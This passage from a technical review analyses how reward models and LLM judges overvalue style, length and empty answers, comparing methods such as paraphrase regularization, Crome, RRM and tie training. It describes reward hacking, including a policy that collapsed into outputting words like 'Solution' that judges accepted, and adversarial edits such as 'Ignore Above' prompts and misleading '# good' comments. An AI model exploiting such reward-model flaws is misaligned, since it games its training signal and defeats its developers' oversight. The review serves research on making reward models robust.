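| | Regularized | 84.9 | 69.1 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

Under changes other than paraphrase, the regularized model lost about half as much accuracy as the standard model on Chat and on Chat Hard, where the two responses differ more subtly. Its loss was about a third smaller on Safety and a quarter smaller on Reasoning, which covers code and arithmetic. Adding the paraphrases as extra examples achieved roughly half of each reduction, so the regularization penalty also contributed substantially.

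Some of this transfer goes well beyond rewording. Wu and colleagues paraphrased only responses in training, yet eight of the transformations change only the prompt. In one of these, "Ignore Above", the prompt begins with a copy of the better response, followed by an instruction to ignore it. They trained models with different values of α, which sets the strength of the penalty, and found that models with a stronger penalty lost less accuracy under this change too.

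### How much accuracy improved

The loss of accuracy from original to transformed items can shrink because a model does better on the transformed items or because it does worse on the originals. On Chat and Chat Hard, the regularized model did both. Its total loss on Chat (paraphrase included) was 7.4 points smaller than the standard model's, with 4.3 points due to better accuracy on transformed items and 3.1 to worse accuracy on the originals. On Chat Hard, the two parts were 3.6 and 4.2 points. On Safety, the regularized model was less accurate than the standard one even on transformed items (73.1% against 75.3%), so its loss was smaller only because it was less accurate on the originals.

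A less accurate model also has less accuracy to lose, since random scoring gets 50%. A rough way to correct for this is to measure how much of a model's accuracy above 50% remains after the transformations. The standard model keeps 65% of it on Chat, 20% on Chat Hard, 73% on Safety and 43% on Reasoning, while the regularized model keeps 80%, 47%, 80% and 55%. By this measure, robustness improved in all four categories. But on Safety, the standard model is still more accurate with or without the transformations, so a developer who cares about correct rankings would prefer it.

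Wu and colleagues treat accuracy on transformed items as the better guide to quality. They argue that accuracy on the original items is a poor measure because models can overfit to a benchmark's quirks. In the extreme case, a model that memorized RewardBench would get every original item right but could get every transformed one wrong. They suggest that Safety did not improve because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but they note that Reasoning improved even though the dataset has no explicit code or arithmetic either.

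In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model that favors boxes gets undeserved credit on these items, so losing that credit would be an improvement. But on the original benchmark, the regularized model lost the least accuracy in Reasoning, the category that contains these items. It lost 1.7 points there, compared with 5.7 on Safety and 4.2 on Chat Hard.

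Another possibility is that the training discarded useful information. Small differences in wording can matter on Chat Hard, and a model trained on imperfect paraphrases may learn to overlook some of them. The augmented model, which had no consistency penalty, lost 3.1 points on Chat Hard and 4.8 on Safety, compared with 4.2 and 5.7 for the model trained with the penalty. Most of the loss in those categories therefore seems to come from training on the paraphrases, while most of the loss on Chat seems to come from the penalty. We can't tell from the published results how much of the lost accuracy was undeserved.

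Oddly, the loss under paraphrase itself barely moved on Chat Hard, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the loss under other changes nearly halved. This is possibly because automatic paraphrases of subtle items sometimes change which response is better, in which case training could not remove the loss. On Reasoning, the loss under paraphrase rose slightly, but that figure is hard to interpret because the paper's list of transformations excludes mathematics and code from paraphrasing, and Reasoning consists of those two.

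### What the transformations change

Wu and colleagues instructed the paraphrasing model to rewrite the text "while maintaining the style". If the model does so, a bulleted answer stays bulleted and a confident one stays confident. The toy reward model then gives the original and the paraphrase the same list bonus w, so the penalty does not directly reduce w during training.

The bonus could even grow if training shifts some weight from exact wording to formatting, as it shifted weight from bullets to headings in the linear example. Wu and colleagues did not measure this.

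Real paraphrases can change length as well as wording. One of the printed examples turns the eight-word sentence "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins" into a 14-word one. Training on many such pairs might unintentionally reduce a reward model's preference for length.

This suggests a fairly simple reason for some of the transfer. Paraphrases, typos, stray spaces and lookalike letters all change the exact characters and words of a response, so a reward model that depends less on those characters and words will be more robust to all of these changes. It is harder to see why the same training should help when only the prompt changes.

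The design of the benchmark also limits what it can show about style. Seventeen of the 28 transformations make the same kind of change to both responses, and eight change only the prompt. A bonus that goes equally to both responses cancels in such tests. Only three transformations treat the better and worse responses differently:

- **Swapped answer formats.** In mathematics items, the wrong solution gets the LaTeX box and the correct one gets the "Answer" heading.
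- **Misleading comments.** In Python items, each line of the correct program ends with the comment "# bad" and each line of the faulty program with "# good".
- **Appended code.** Each program is followed by the other one, placed after a return statement so that it never runs.

The accuracy of public models varies widely with the kind of rewrite. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 93% of the Python items correctly, with or without the comment "# bad" on both programs, but only 22% with the misleading comments. Eight of the ten public models that Wu and colleagues tested fell below 50% with the misleading comments. Swapping the answer formats had a smaller effect, lowering the Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%.

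All three of these transformations apply only to Reasoning items, where paraphrase training produced the smallest proportional gains. The large gains on Chat and Chat Hard come entirely from tests that treat both responses the same way. The paper gives separate results only for the Ignore Above transformation, so it doesn't show how the regularized model did on the three exceptions. The Reasoning average is weak evidence about any one of them because it also includes other difficult changes, such as encoding the prompt in a simple cipher.

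Even the three exceptions only partly resemble a bad answer in an attractive style. The swapped answer format is the closest match. A "# good" comment is a claim about quality, so a reward model might favor it for reasons unrelated to style. reWordBench has no conversation items in which only the worse answer gains bullet points, extra length or a confident tone.

### Rewrites that keep the style and rewrites that remove it

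*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rewrites that preserve style with rewrites that remove it, but for a different problem, choosing among candidate responses without retraining. The method generates several rewrites of each candidate, scores them all with a reward model, and computes the standard deviation of the scores. It then favors candidates with high scores that vary little across rewrites.

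One set of rewrites kept the tone, overall style and length of the response about the same. A second set removed padding, flattery, unnecessary apologies and rigid formatting but kept the facts and the final answer. A third combined the two, with four rewrites of each kind. Zou and colleagues added the second and third sets because style-preserving rewrites may keep the feature that a reward model overvalues.

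The toy reward model shows why the combination could be useful. Suppose a candidate has a list worth 0.64 points. If all eight rewrites keep the list or all eight remove it, the standard deviation of their scores is zero, because either all of them get the bonus or none do. If four keep it and four remove it, the standard deviation is 0.34, which shows that the score depends on the list.

The results roughly fit this picture. Zou and colleagues measured how well the variation in scores predicted disagreement among human raters. On prompts chosen to expose surface biases, the rank correlation was 0.46 with style-preserving rewrites, 0.54 with style-removing ones and 0.57 with the combination. Over all prompts, the three correlations were closer together, at 0.65, 0.61 and 0.67.

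They also used each set to select responses, which people then rated. On the worst-rated tenth of the bias-exposing prompts, the average rating was 5.83 when the method simply picked the highest-scoring response, 6.87 with style-preserving rewrites, 7.20 with style-removing rewrites and 7.35 with the combination. Over all prompts, however, the style-preserving rewrites gave the highest average rating, 8.08, compared with 7.96 for the combination.

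These differences are modest, and the paper reports no error margins for them. The two kinds of rewrite also overlap somewhat, because the style-preserving instruction allows small formatting changes. Still, the results suggest that style-preserving paraphrases fail to expose some of a reward model's surface biases, so a consistency penalty trained on such paraphrases would do little to reduce those biases. Zou and colleagues did not retrain a reward model, so their experiment cannot show whether adding style-removing rewrites to the training data would improve transfer.

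### Whether better scores led to better responses

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the regularized model was more useful for choosing responses. For best-of-64 selection, they used the 2,985 RewardBench prompts and 3,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions. For fine-tuning, they trained the policy on the selected responses to UltraFeedback prompts, then sampled one response from it for each RewardBench prompt.

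With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, responses chosen by the regularized reward model beat those chosen by the standard one in all settings, with a win rate of up to 59%. This matters because a style bonus can change which of the 64 candidates is chosen, unlike in a two-sided test.

The main weakness is that the comparison relies on language-model judges, which have surface preferences of their own. A reward model with the same preferences would win without producing better answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct also wrote the paraphrases used in training, which could favour the regularized model in ways that are hard to predict. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation might give further insight.

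They checked whether the judge was simply rewarding length. Among pairs of responses whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, the regularized model won 58% of comparisons in best-of-64 on RewardBench, 57% in best-of-64 on UltraFeedback and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so its standard error is between three and five percentage points. The first two results are suggestive, but the fine-tuning result is indistinguishable from a tie. They did not run a similar check for formatting or tone.

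Both set-ups also put fairly limited pressure on the reward model. They select from responses the starting policy already writes, and the fine-tuning was a single round. Wu and colleagues repeated it and saw little further improvement in quality. A long reinforcement learning run has more opportunity to amplify a rare habit.

### Training against one misleading cue

Studies of other language models offer some evidence on how far such training can generalize. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer multiple-choice questions while ignoring claims about what most people choose, such as "90% of people choose X". The claim pointed to the correct option in half of the training questions and to a wrong one in the other half, so following it gave no advantage. The models received a bonus for answering correctly despite a misleading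 claim, a penalty for following a misleading claim, and nothing extra for agreeing with a claim that pointed to the correct option.

Training used questions from mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. The test used 432 questions from four other subjects, with three kinds of cue not used in training: appeals to experts or research, irrelevant information, and the order of the two options. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which a model kept the answer it gave without the cue. The cue favoured the wrong option in the first three rows, and the correct option came second in the last row.

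| Cue | In training | Qwen3-1.7B before | Qwen3-1.7B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about the majority | Yes | 58.0 | 76.2 | 63.6 | 80.0 |
| Appeal to experts | No | 63.9 | 77.7 | 68.5 | 72.9 |
| Irrelevant information | No | 62.5 | 68.7 | 40.6 | 79.7 |
| Correct option second | No | 45.4 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 36.4 |

Training on majority claims helped with the two other cues that add text to the question, though the gain varied a lot between models. On expert appeals, the 4B model's gain was small enough to be chance, while the 1.7B model gained 14 points and a 3B Llama model gained 27.

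There are two reasons to be cautious about the largest gain, 39 points on irrelevant information. Wang and colleagues point out that the training cue and the irrelevant information both came after the answer options, so the model may partly have learned to discount text in that position. The untrained 4B model's four figures for irrelevant information are also almost identical on the validation and test questions, which looks like a copying error because the two sets cover different subjects and the model's other results differ between them. The gain on the validation questions was 30 points, which is still large.

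The benefit of training against majority claims did not transfer to option order. Before training, the 4B model was 46 points more accurate when the correct option came first than when it came second, and afterwards the gap was 50 points. For the 1.7B model, the gap grew from 20 points to 32. The preference for the first option may therefore have become slightly stronger.

When Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model only on misleading majority claims, it kept its answer more often when a claim was wrong (84.2% of cases, up from 63.6%) but less often when the claim was right (71.2%, down from 90.4%). It had learned to oppose the majority instead of ignoring it. This bears on how many counterfactual pairs a developer should add, because the toy reward model similarly starts to penalize lists after too many such pairs.

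The study by Wang and colleagues is only loosely comparable to work on reward models. Its models answered questions with known correct answers, and the cues were claims in the prompt, whereas style augmentation changes the form of the response being judged. Wang and colleagues note that they have not tested open-ended judging. As in the text-classification studies, training transferred better to cues that resembled the training cue.

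### Training against empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare a response with a reference answer and return YES or NO. These judges are not preference models, but they also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. A collapsed training run revealed the problem. The policy had begun to write only a few words, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge accepted them as correct.

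Many other judges made the same mistake. Across five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted such empty answers 67% of the time on average. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o accepted a single blank space as correct 36% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix this with data augmentation, adding 20,000 new responses to a set of 160,000 judged ones. To make each new response, they had GPT-4o-mini solve a problem step by step, kept only the first sentence of its solution, and labelled it NO. A typical example is just the statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average."

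Zhao and colleagues tested with ten empty answers, after checking that none of them appeared among the added examples. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The rest were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. After training, a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted them 0.1% of the time on average. Its highest acceptance rate for any one answer on any set of questions was 2.9%.

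Most of this improvement seems to come from ordinary training on judging rather than from the augmentation. Before any training as a judge, the same base model accepted the empty answers 12.6% of the time. An existing judge trained from that base model on the original 160,000 examples accepted them 1.1% of the time. That difference covers 11.5 of the 12.5 points, which leaves one point to attribute to the added examples.

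That last point comes almost entirely from NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, because the judge without augmentation was already near zero on the other four sets. On NaturalReasoning, its average acceptance rate was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the augmented judge. Acceptance of a blank space fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, of a colon from 11.0% to 2.9%, and of "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%. Training on full opening sentences appears to have helped with blanks and punctuation, which look nothing like those sentences. Zhao and colleagues also trained a 32B judge with augmentation, which averaged 3.6% on these questions. They report no 32B judge trained without it, so the effect of augmentation at that size is unknown.

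The judge showed little sign of having learned to reject too much, which was a risk because every added example had the label NO. Its agreement with human judgments, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained without the added examples. On VerifyBench, a separate test of such judges, it was about half a point less accurate on the standard items and two points more accurate on the hard ones.

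The judge does transfer to unseen inputs here, but this case is unusually easy. None of the ten test answers or the 20,000 training examples answers the question, so a judge can reject them all just by checking whether an answer is present. A preference model faces a harder task when both responses answer the question and the worse one is longer, better formatted or more confident. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work phrases at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result. Such a phrase can follow a complete but wrong solution, and the judge would then have to find the error.

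## Augmentation that does not list the styles in advance

A reward model can keep rewarding a style that the augmentation examples leave out, or even reward it more, and no developer can list every style a policy might produce. Several groups have therefore built training data without such a list. One approach is to show the reward model which qualities should decide a comparison. Another is to create pairs in which style differences, including ones no one has noticed, no longer predict the label.

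Both approaches can cover styles that nobody listed, as long as those styles appear in the training responses. A policy may later develop a habit that appears in none of them, and robustness to that habit requires a further assumption, which differs by method.

### Changing one quality at a time

Srivastava and colleagues designed Crome so that developers only need to know what makes an answer good. They started from about 60,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash reads both answers and names five attributes that matter for that prompt, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrites the chosen answer to be worse on one attribute, or the rejected answer to be better on one, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged. The original and its rewrite form a new preference pair. A further prompt checks that only the intended attribute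 changed.

Suppose raters comparing answers to "How do I reset my router?" preferred the plain answer "Hold the reset button for ten seconds" to a bulleted list that says to unplug the router and hold the button for one second. Making the plain answer less accurate might give "Hold the power button for ten seconds", which is ranked below the original. Making the list more accurate might change "one second" to "ten seconds", and the corrected list is ranked above the old one. Both answers in each new pair have the same style, so the toy model's list bonus w cancels. Training on these pairs makes the score more sensitive to accuracy but does not directly change w.

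The ties under unrelated questions, such as the plain answer and the bulleted one under "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", reduce w. A model that still gives the bulleted answer 0.64 more points has a higher loss on that pair, so training lowers the bonus. Srivastava and colleagues treat the rewritten pairs the same way, because changing an answer's content often changes its style too. An answer made more complete tends to get longer and may gain bullets, which would otherwise teach the model to prefer bullets.

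The full loss is

loss = −Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [ log σ(Δ′) + log σ(−Δ′) ]

Here Δ is the better answer's lead in the original and rewritten pairs, and Δ′ is the gap between two tied answers. Srivastava and colleagues set λ = 1. (This again corrects the sign of the printed tie term.)

Crome's claim to cover unknown styles depends on Gemini naming only qualities that make an answer better, but its instructions don't tell it to leave out style. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and Gemini gives "Format" a weight of 0.15, which is reasonable because the user asked for a table. But Gemini also counts a short opening sentence that acknowledges the question as a sign of good format, and its improved answer begins with one. Elsewhere, Srivastava and colleagues list a polite opening, "Sure, I can help you with that", among the features a reward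 model should ignore. If Gemini names format as an attribute for prompts that don't call for a particular layout, the rewritten pairs will increase the extra reward the model gives to lists.

### An idealized guarantee

Srivastava and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of Crome. Each attribute is either present or absent. True quality depends only on k causal attributes and their pairwise combinations, but the reward model can also use ℓ spurious style attributes. If each rewrite flips exactly one causal attribute and changes no style attributes, the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of ℓ. Going from 100 style attributes to 10,000 would roughly double the number of rewrites needed for the same precision.

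This would largely solve the coverage problem, but the result depends heavily on the fitting method. Because the rewrites never change style, any weight that applies only to style cancels within each pair, so the pairs cannot determine its value. The regression assumed in the theorem sets such weights to zero because it picks the solution with the smallest total weight among all those that fit the data. Neural network training has no such rule. Crome also keeps the original preference pairs in its training data, and lists are favored in those pairs.

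The assumption that rewrites do not change style also conflicts with the paper's reason for adding ties, which is that style often changes along with content. The bound is loose for small k. With the five attributes that Crome uses, it allows a larger error than setting every weight to zero would produce. The theorem therefore describes a mechanism that might work, but it gives little reason to expect a trained reward model to ignore a style that was not in its training data.

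### Answers to the wrong question

Crome's unrelated questions resemble the shuffled data in RRM, for which Liu and colleagues offer a causal argument. They divide the influences on a rater's choice into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both responses, and artifacts such as length, bold type and stock phrases, which depend on the responses alone. In ordinary preference data both responses address the prompt, so the two influences are hard to tell apart.

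Shuffling responses across prompts separates artifacts from preference labels. The same two responses appear under several prompts with the same artifacts but different labels. An on-topic response also wins against many off-topic ones, whose artifacts vary. Each original pair yields 14 new pairs. Eight match an on-topic response against an off-topic one, and six are ties between off-topic responses. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model trained on the enlarged dataset has no causal link from artifact to preference.

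That conclusion seems too strong, because the original pairs remain in the data. When both responses are on topic, the labels still favor lists as often as before. A reward model can fit both the old and new pairs by learning to reward lists only in relevant answers.

The toy model illustrates this if it has one bonus, w₀, for any list and an extra bonus, w₁, for a list in an on-topic answer. The original pairs require w₀ + w₁ = 0.64, and the off-topic ties require w₀ = 0. Setting w₁ = 0.64 satisfies both exactly and leaves the total bonus for lists in relevant answers unchanged. With a single bonus for all lists, equal numbers of original pairs and ties would reduce that bonus to about 0.31.

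Srivastava and colleagues describe their own ties similarly, writing that the reward model learns from them "that bullet points should be rewarded only if the content of the answer is ...". Almost every response during policy training is relevant, so this lesson would give little protection.

The filtering step could weaken the ties further. Liu and colleagues use a standard reward model to score a random half of the new pairs and keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2. Srivastava and colleagues filter in much the same way. To keep a tie, the model must give one response a probability of at least 70%, which requires a gap of 0.85 points. A list bonus of 0.64 gives a probability of only 65.5%, so the filter would drop a tie in which the list was the only difference, even though the earlier calculation with β = 0.1 showed that a policy can still gain a lot by exploiting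 a bonus that size. Real off-topic responses differ in many ways, however, and some ties would pass because several small bonuses add up.

RRM's results suggest that the network doesn't fully rely on this loophole. Liu and colleagues trained a standard reward model on 700,000 preference pairs and an RRM model on those pairs plus the filtered additions, 2.4 million in total. They then used each model to pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval-2, where a language-model judge compares a policy's responses with GPT-4's. The responses RRM selected averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for the standard model. The candidates were all written for the prompt in question, so the preference for length must have weakened among relevant answers too. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the responses would win at equal length, was 62.8% with RRM, up from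 40.5% with the standard model.

Length may account for most of this improvement. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on ranked pairs of responses. Each reward model ranked five responses per prompt, and the policy trained on the best and worst. They also included ODIN, which removes only the effect of length on the score.

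| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7 | 43.2 | 1,722 |

ODIN, which addresses only length, achieved 78% of RRM's gain in length-controlled win rate. RRM's remaining lead may come from relying less on other artifacts or from judging relevance better. Dropping the ties made almost no difference, so most of RRM's gain seems to come from the pairs that compare on-topic responses with off-topic ones.

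On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from Chat Hard, up from 51.5% to 65.6%, and Safety, up from 78.5% to 83.9%, while Reasoning fell by four points.

Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses before training, then put the same phrase in front of some of the candidates in best-of-n selection. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the standard model did. The method didn't need the phrase to be specified in advance, which is an advantage over a list of known styles. But the phrase was in the training data, where shuffling placed it on both winning and losing responses. A phrase that first appears during policy training would not have been shuffled this way. The argument for RRM applies to such a phrase only if the network has learned a general rule to ignore whatever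 doesn't depend on the prompt, and Liu and colleagues did not test a style introduced after the reward model was trained.

Their definition of an artifact also excludes some style preferences. If raters favor lists mainly for how-to questions, the preference depends on the prompt, so it counts as contextual signal even when the list adds nothing.

### Crome against RRM

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM and a standard model, training all three on UltraFeedback. The table gives percent accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. A pairwise model compares two responses and picks the better one, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each response separately.

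| Type | Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Standard | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| | RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| | Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Bradley-Terry | Standard | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| | RRM | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
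| | Crome | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Crome has the best average in every comparison, but more than 90% of its lead over RRM on RewardBench in the pairwise setting comes from Safety and Reasoning. On Chat Hard, Crome leads RRM by about one point in the pairwise setting and trails it by three in the Bradley-Terry setting. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, Crome trails RRM on Chat Hard in both settings. Its advantage seems to come more from identifying safe or correct answers better than from being less sensitive to style.

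The knowledge behind Crome's lead could easily come from Gemini, which judged and rewrote answers for Crome but not for the other two models. When Srivastava and colleagues used the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT instead, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method adds something beyond the stronger model's knowledge. That may be right, but more than half of the advantage on reWordBench disappeared without Gemini. A fairer comparison would give RRM additional preference labels from Gemini.

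reWordBench is the nearest thing to a test on unseen changes, because Wu and colleagues chose its transformations independently and none of them went into Crome's training. Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct the benchmark, which was not public, and tested 23 transformations. The pairwise Crome model did better on 21 of them. The two exceptions appear only in a bar chart, and the text doesn't name them. The paper gives an aggregate gain of up to 9.1%, although its own averages imply 8.0 points over RRM and 12.7 over the standard model.

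Part of that gain reflects Crome's higher accuracy before any transformation. By the paper's calculation, Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy between RewardBench and reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. The difference in robustness is therefore fairly small. Most of these transformations also change both responses in the same way, so a bonus for style would cancel out.

One of the variants that Srivastava and colleagues tried would close the relevance loophole. They rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, then labelled the two answers a tie on their original question. Such ties directly discourage the reward model from favouring lists in relevant answers. This variant did best on reWordBench, while ties on unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The rewrites didn't match the winner's content perfectly, so some of the tie labels were probably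 wrong. All variants with ties did better than Crome trained on the rewritten pairs alone.

GPT-4 judged best-of-n selections on RewardBench prompts and was instructed to put content ahead of style, formatting and length. At n = 32, Crome's selections won 44.8% of comparisons with the standard model's, lost 21.9% and tied the rest. At n = 4, they won 28.1% and lost 13.9%. Excluding ties, Crome won about two-thirds of comparisons at every n, against both the standard model and RRM. Its margin widens with n because ties become rarer, presumably since two reward models are less likely to pick the same response from a larger set. Srivastava and colleagues regard consistent gains at larger n as evidence of robustness to rare spurious features, but there is no sign that Crome's relative advantage grows with n.

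The results were more worrying on WildGuardTest, a safety test that includes harmful requests, where attacks succeeded more often as selection pressure increased. At n = 2, between 32% and 33% of attacks succeeded with each of the three reward models. At n = 32, the share was 42.1% with the standard model, 41.7% with RRM and 39.4% with Crome, which had the smallest increase.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to entirely new kinds of spurious feature "remains an empirical question". A few reWordBench transformations come close to testing this, because they treat the better and worse answers differently, but they apply only to code and mathematics. Srivastava and colleagues report no test in which only the worse answer to a conversational prompt gains a style absent from training.

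### Several answers to one prompt

If stylistic variety itself helps, it should help even when the amount of training data stays the same. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, but they tested an auxiliary model, not a reward model.

The auxiliary model, a prompt decoder, predicts the prompt from the response. A language model first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The decoder then predicts this embedding from a similar representation of the response. A small error suggests that the response addresses what the user asked. If the decoder receives several responses to each prompt, the content they share should help its prediction, while differences in length or tone should average out.

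Lu and colleagues trained three decoders. The first used 20,000 prompts and the second used 80,000, with one response per prompt. The third used the same 20,000 prompts as the first but added responses from three other language models, for a total of 80,000 responses. The test used 300 responses that were the better of a pair according to human raters or benchmark labels. GPT-4o-mini rewrote half of them to be longer and the other half to be more flattering, while keeping the facts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the decoder's error was lower for the original than for the rewrite.

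| Training data | Helpfulness | Mathematics | Safety | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 prompts, one response each | 73 | 94 | 71 | 79.3 |
| 80,000 prompts, one response each | 75 | 98 | 77 | 83.3 |
| 20,000 prompts, four responses each | 86 | 93 | 84 | 87.7 |

With the total number of responses held equal, four responses per prompt scored 4.4 points higher overall and 11 points higher on helpfulness, but five points lower on mathematics. The comparison separates variety from quantity reasonably well, but the added responses came from large, recent models, so they may have been better as well as more varied. Each domain has only 100 test items, and Lu and colleagues report each decoder's score from the training epoch that did best on this same test. The overall difference is 13 items and could partly be chance.

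The decoder does not measure quality. When it had to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, its accuracy was about 49% with all three training sets. Lu and colleagues use it as an additional signal when training a reward model, with the loss

loss = −log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ + k(s⁺ − s⁻) )

where s is the decoder's error on each response and k sets the strength of the signal. The loss is lowest when r equals the score that ordinary training would have produced, minus k times the error. Responses from which the decoder can recover the prompt therefore gain reward.

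On RewardBench, this raised the accuracy of a 9B reward model from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. For a 2B model, RRM did slightly better (75.5% against 74.5%). In a separate test, Lu and colleagues lengthened responses to helpfulness prompts and then shortened them again, keeping the content the same. The standard 9B model preferred the shorter version in 24.6% of cases and the new model in 48.0%, close to the 50% expected if length had no effect. When the longer version also drifted slightly off topic, the new model preferred the shorter, on-topic version in 64.2% of cases, up from 50.0%.

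The length result is encouraging because the training data contained no pairs made to differ in length. But length was hardly an unseen style. It varies naturally among four responses to the same prompt, and Lu and colleagues chose the final version of the decoder by how well it resisted lengthening and flattery. They did not test any style picked after that choice.

The theory behind the decoder assumes that a response's representation is the sum of a part that depends on the user's intention and a part that depends on style, and that the style part is independent of the prompt. Real styles often depend on the prompt. For example, numbered lists are more common in answers to how-to questions, so a list helps the decoder predict that the prompt was a how-to question, and averaging over several responses would not remove this connection. The theory also assumes a limit on how much style can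 change the representation. The bound on the decoder's error for a new response includes a term that grows with this limit and does not shrink with more training data. A sufficiently unusual style might exceed the limit, and the bound would then no longer apply.

Rewarding relevance also makes reward models less accurate on harmful prompts, where a refusal can look off topic. The 9B model's Safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though Lu and colleagues turned off the relevance signal for the most extreme cases. RRM fell further in their replication, to 81.0%. This may be because RRM labels any on-topic response as better than a response to another prompt, even when the on-topic response is harmful and the other is a refusal. But Liu and colleagues found that RRM improved Safety, and Lu and colleagues had to change how it handles ties, so the cause is uncertain.

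### Ties between equally good answers

Ties can also come from equally good responses to the same prompt, rather than from unrelated questions. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies ties of this kind. Its theory is about DPO, where the policy's implicit reward for a response is calculated from how much more likely that response has become since training began. DPO's loss has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry loss, so the analysis also helps in thinking about reward models.

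Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of core features, which determine quality, and spurious features, which do not. Moya and colleagues show that training gives weight to spurious features in two ways. A spurious feature may be more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, as lists are in Skywork, or it may correlate with a core feature across pairs and take over some of that feature's predictive value. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) stress in a summary of the work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, that this happens even with correct labels and unlimited data.

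In a tie between two equally good responses with different styles, the core features are the same on both sides, so style can't correlate with them. The "winner" is chosen at random, so no style wins more often. Moya and colleagues prove that adding such ties reduces the weight on spurious features, under a log-linear model and a stability assumption.

Which features lose weight depends on what differs between the tied responses. A follow-up paper by an overlapping group, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculates the effect of a single tie. Let d be the difference in spurious features between the two responses and m the gap in their implicit rewards. The gradient of the tie's loss with respect to the spurious weights is

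(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

The factor tanh(m/2) is zero when the model scores the responses equally and approaches 1 as the gap between their scores grows. The direction is that of d, so if two responses differ only in their bullets, training on the tie changes only the weight for bullets.

Other weights can still change because the model refits the ordinary preference pairs that remain in the training data. Headings can therefore gain weight as bullets lose it, as in the earlier linear example. *Selective Tie Learning* confirms on artificial data that some individual ties increase the model's overall reliance on spurious features.

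Ties that vary many styles at once avoid much of this problem. The analysis in *Selective Tie Learning* assumes that styles vary among the ties in the same way as in the preference data, and the claim that tie training covers unlisted styles depends on an assumption of this kind. Pairs of independently written answers that careful raters judge equal would satisfy it better than pairs made by deleting bullets, because independently written answers also differ in wording, layout, tone and other ways. If a style never varies among the ties, the reward model still gives it whatever weight it learns from the preference data.

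Tie training also depends on raters' judgments of which answers are equally good. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the summary asked what happens if developers can measure only how good an answer looks after careful inspection, not how good it is. The reply was that tie training "can't take you beyond that" measure, but does reduce the weight on features that look good only at a glance. If careful raters slightly overvalue confidence, they will rate a confident answer equal to a slightly better hesitant one, and training on these ties will preserve the bias. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper on the causal assumptions behind generalization to unseen texts, similarly recommends targeted interventions when collecting preference data, because observed choices alone have inherent limits.

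*Selective Tie Learning* compares two ways to choose ties when there are too many to train on: picking those with the largest reward gaps and picking at random. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct recommends one of two hotels. Quality depends mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlate with quality in training, but the correlation is reversed in the test. Each tie pairs a hotel's profile with a copy in which all seven details are replaced. With 500 ties, accuracy on the reversed test was 92.1% when they were chosen by reward gap and 74.6% when they were chosen at random.

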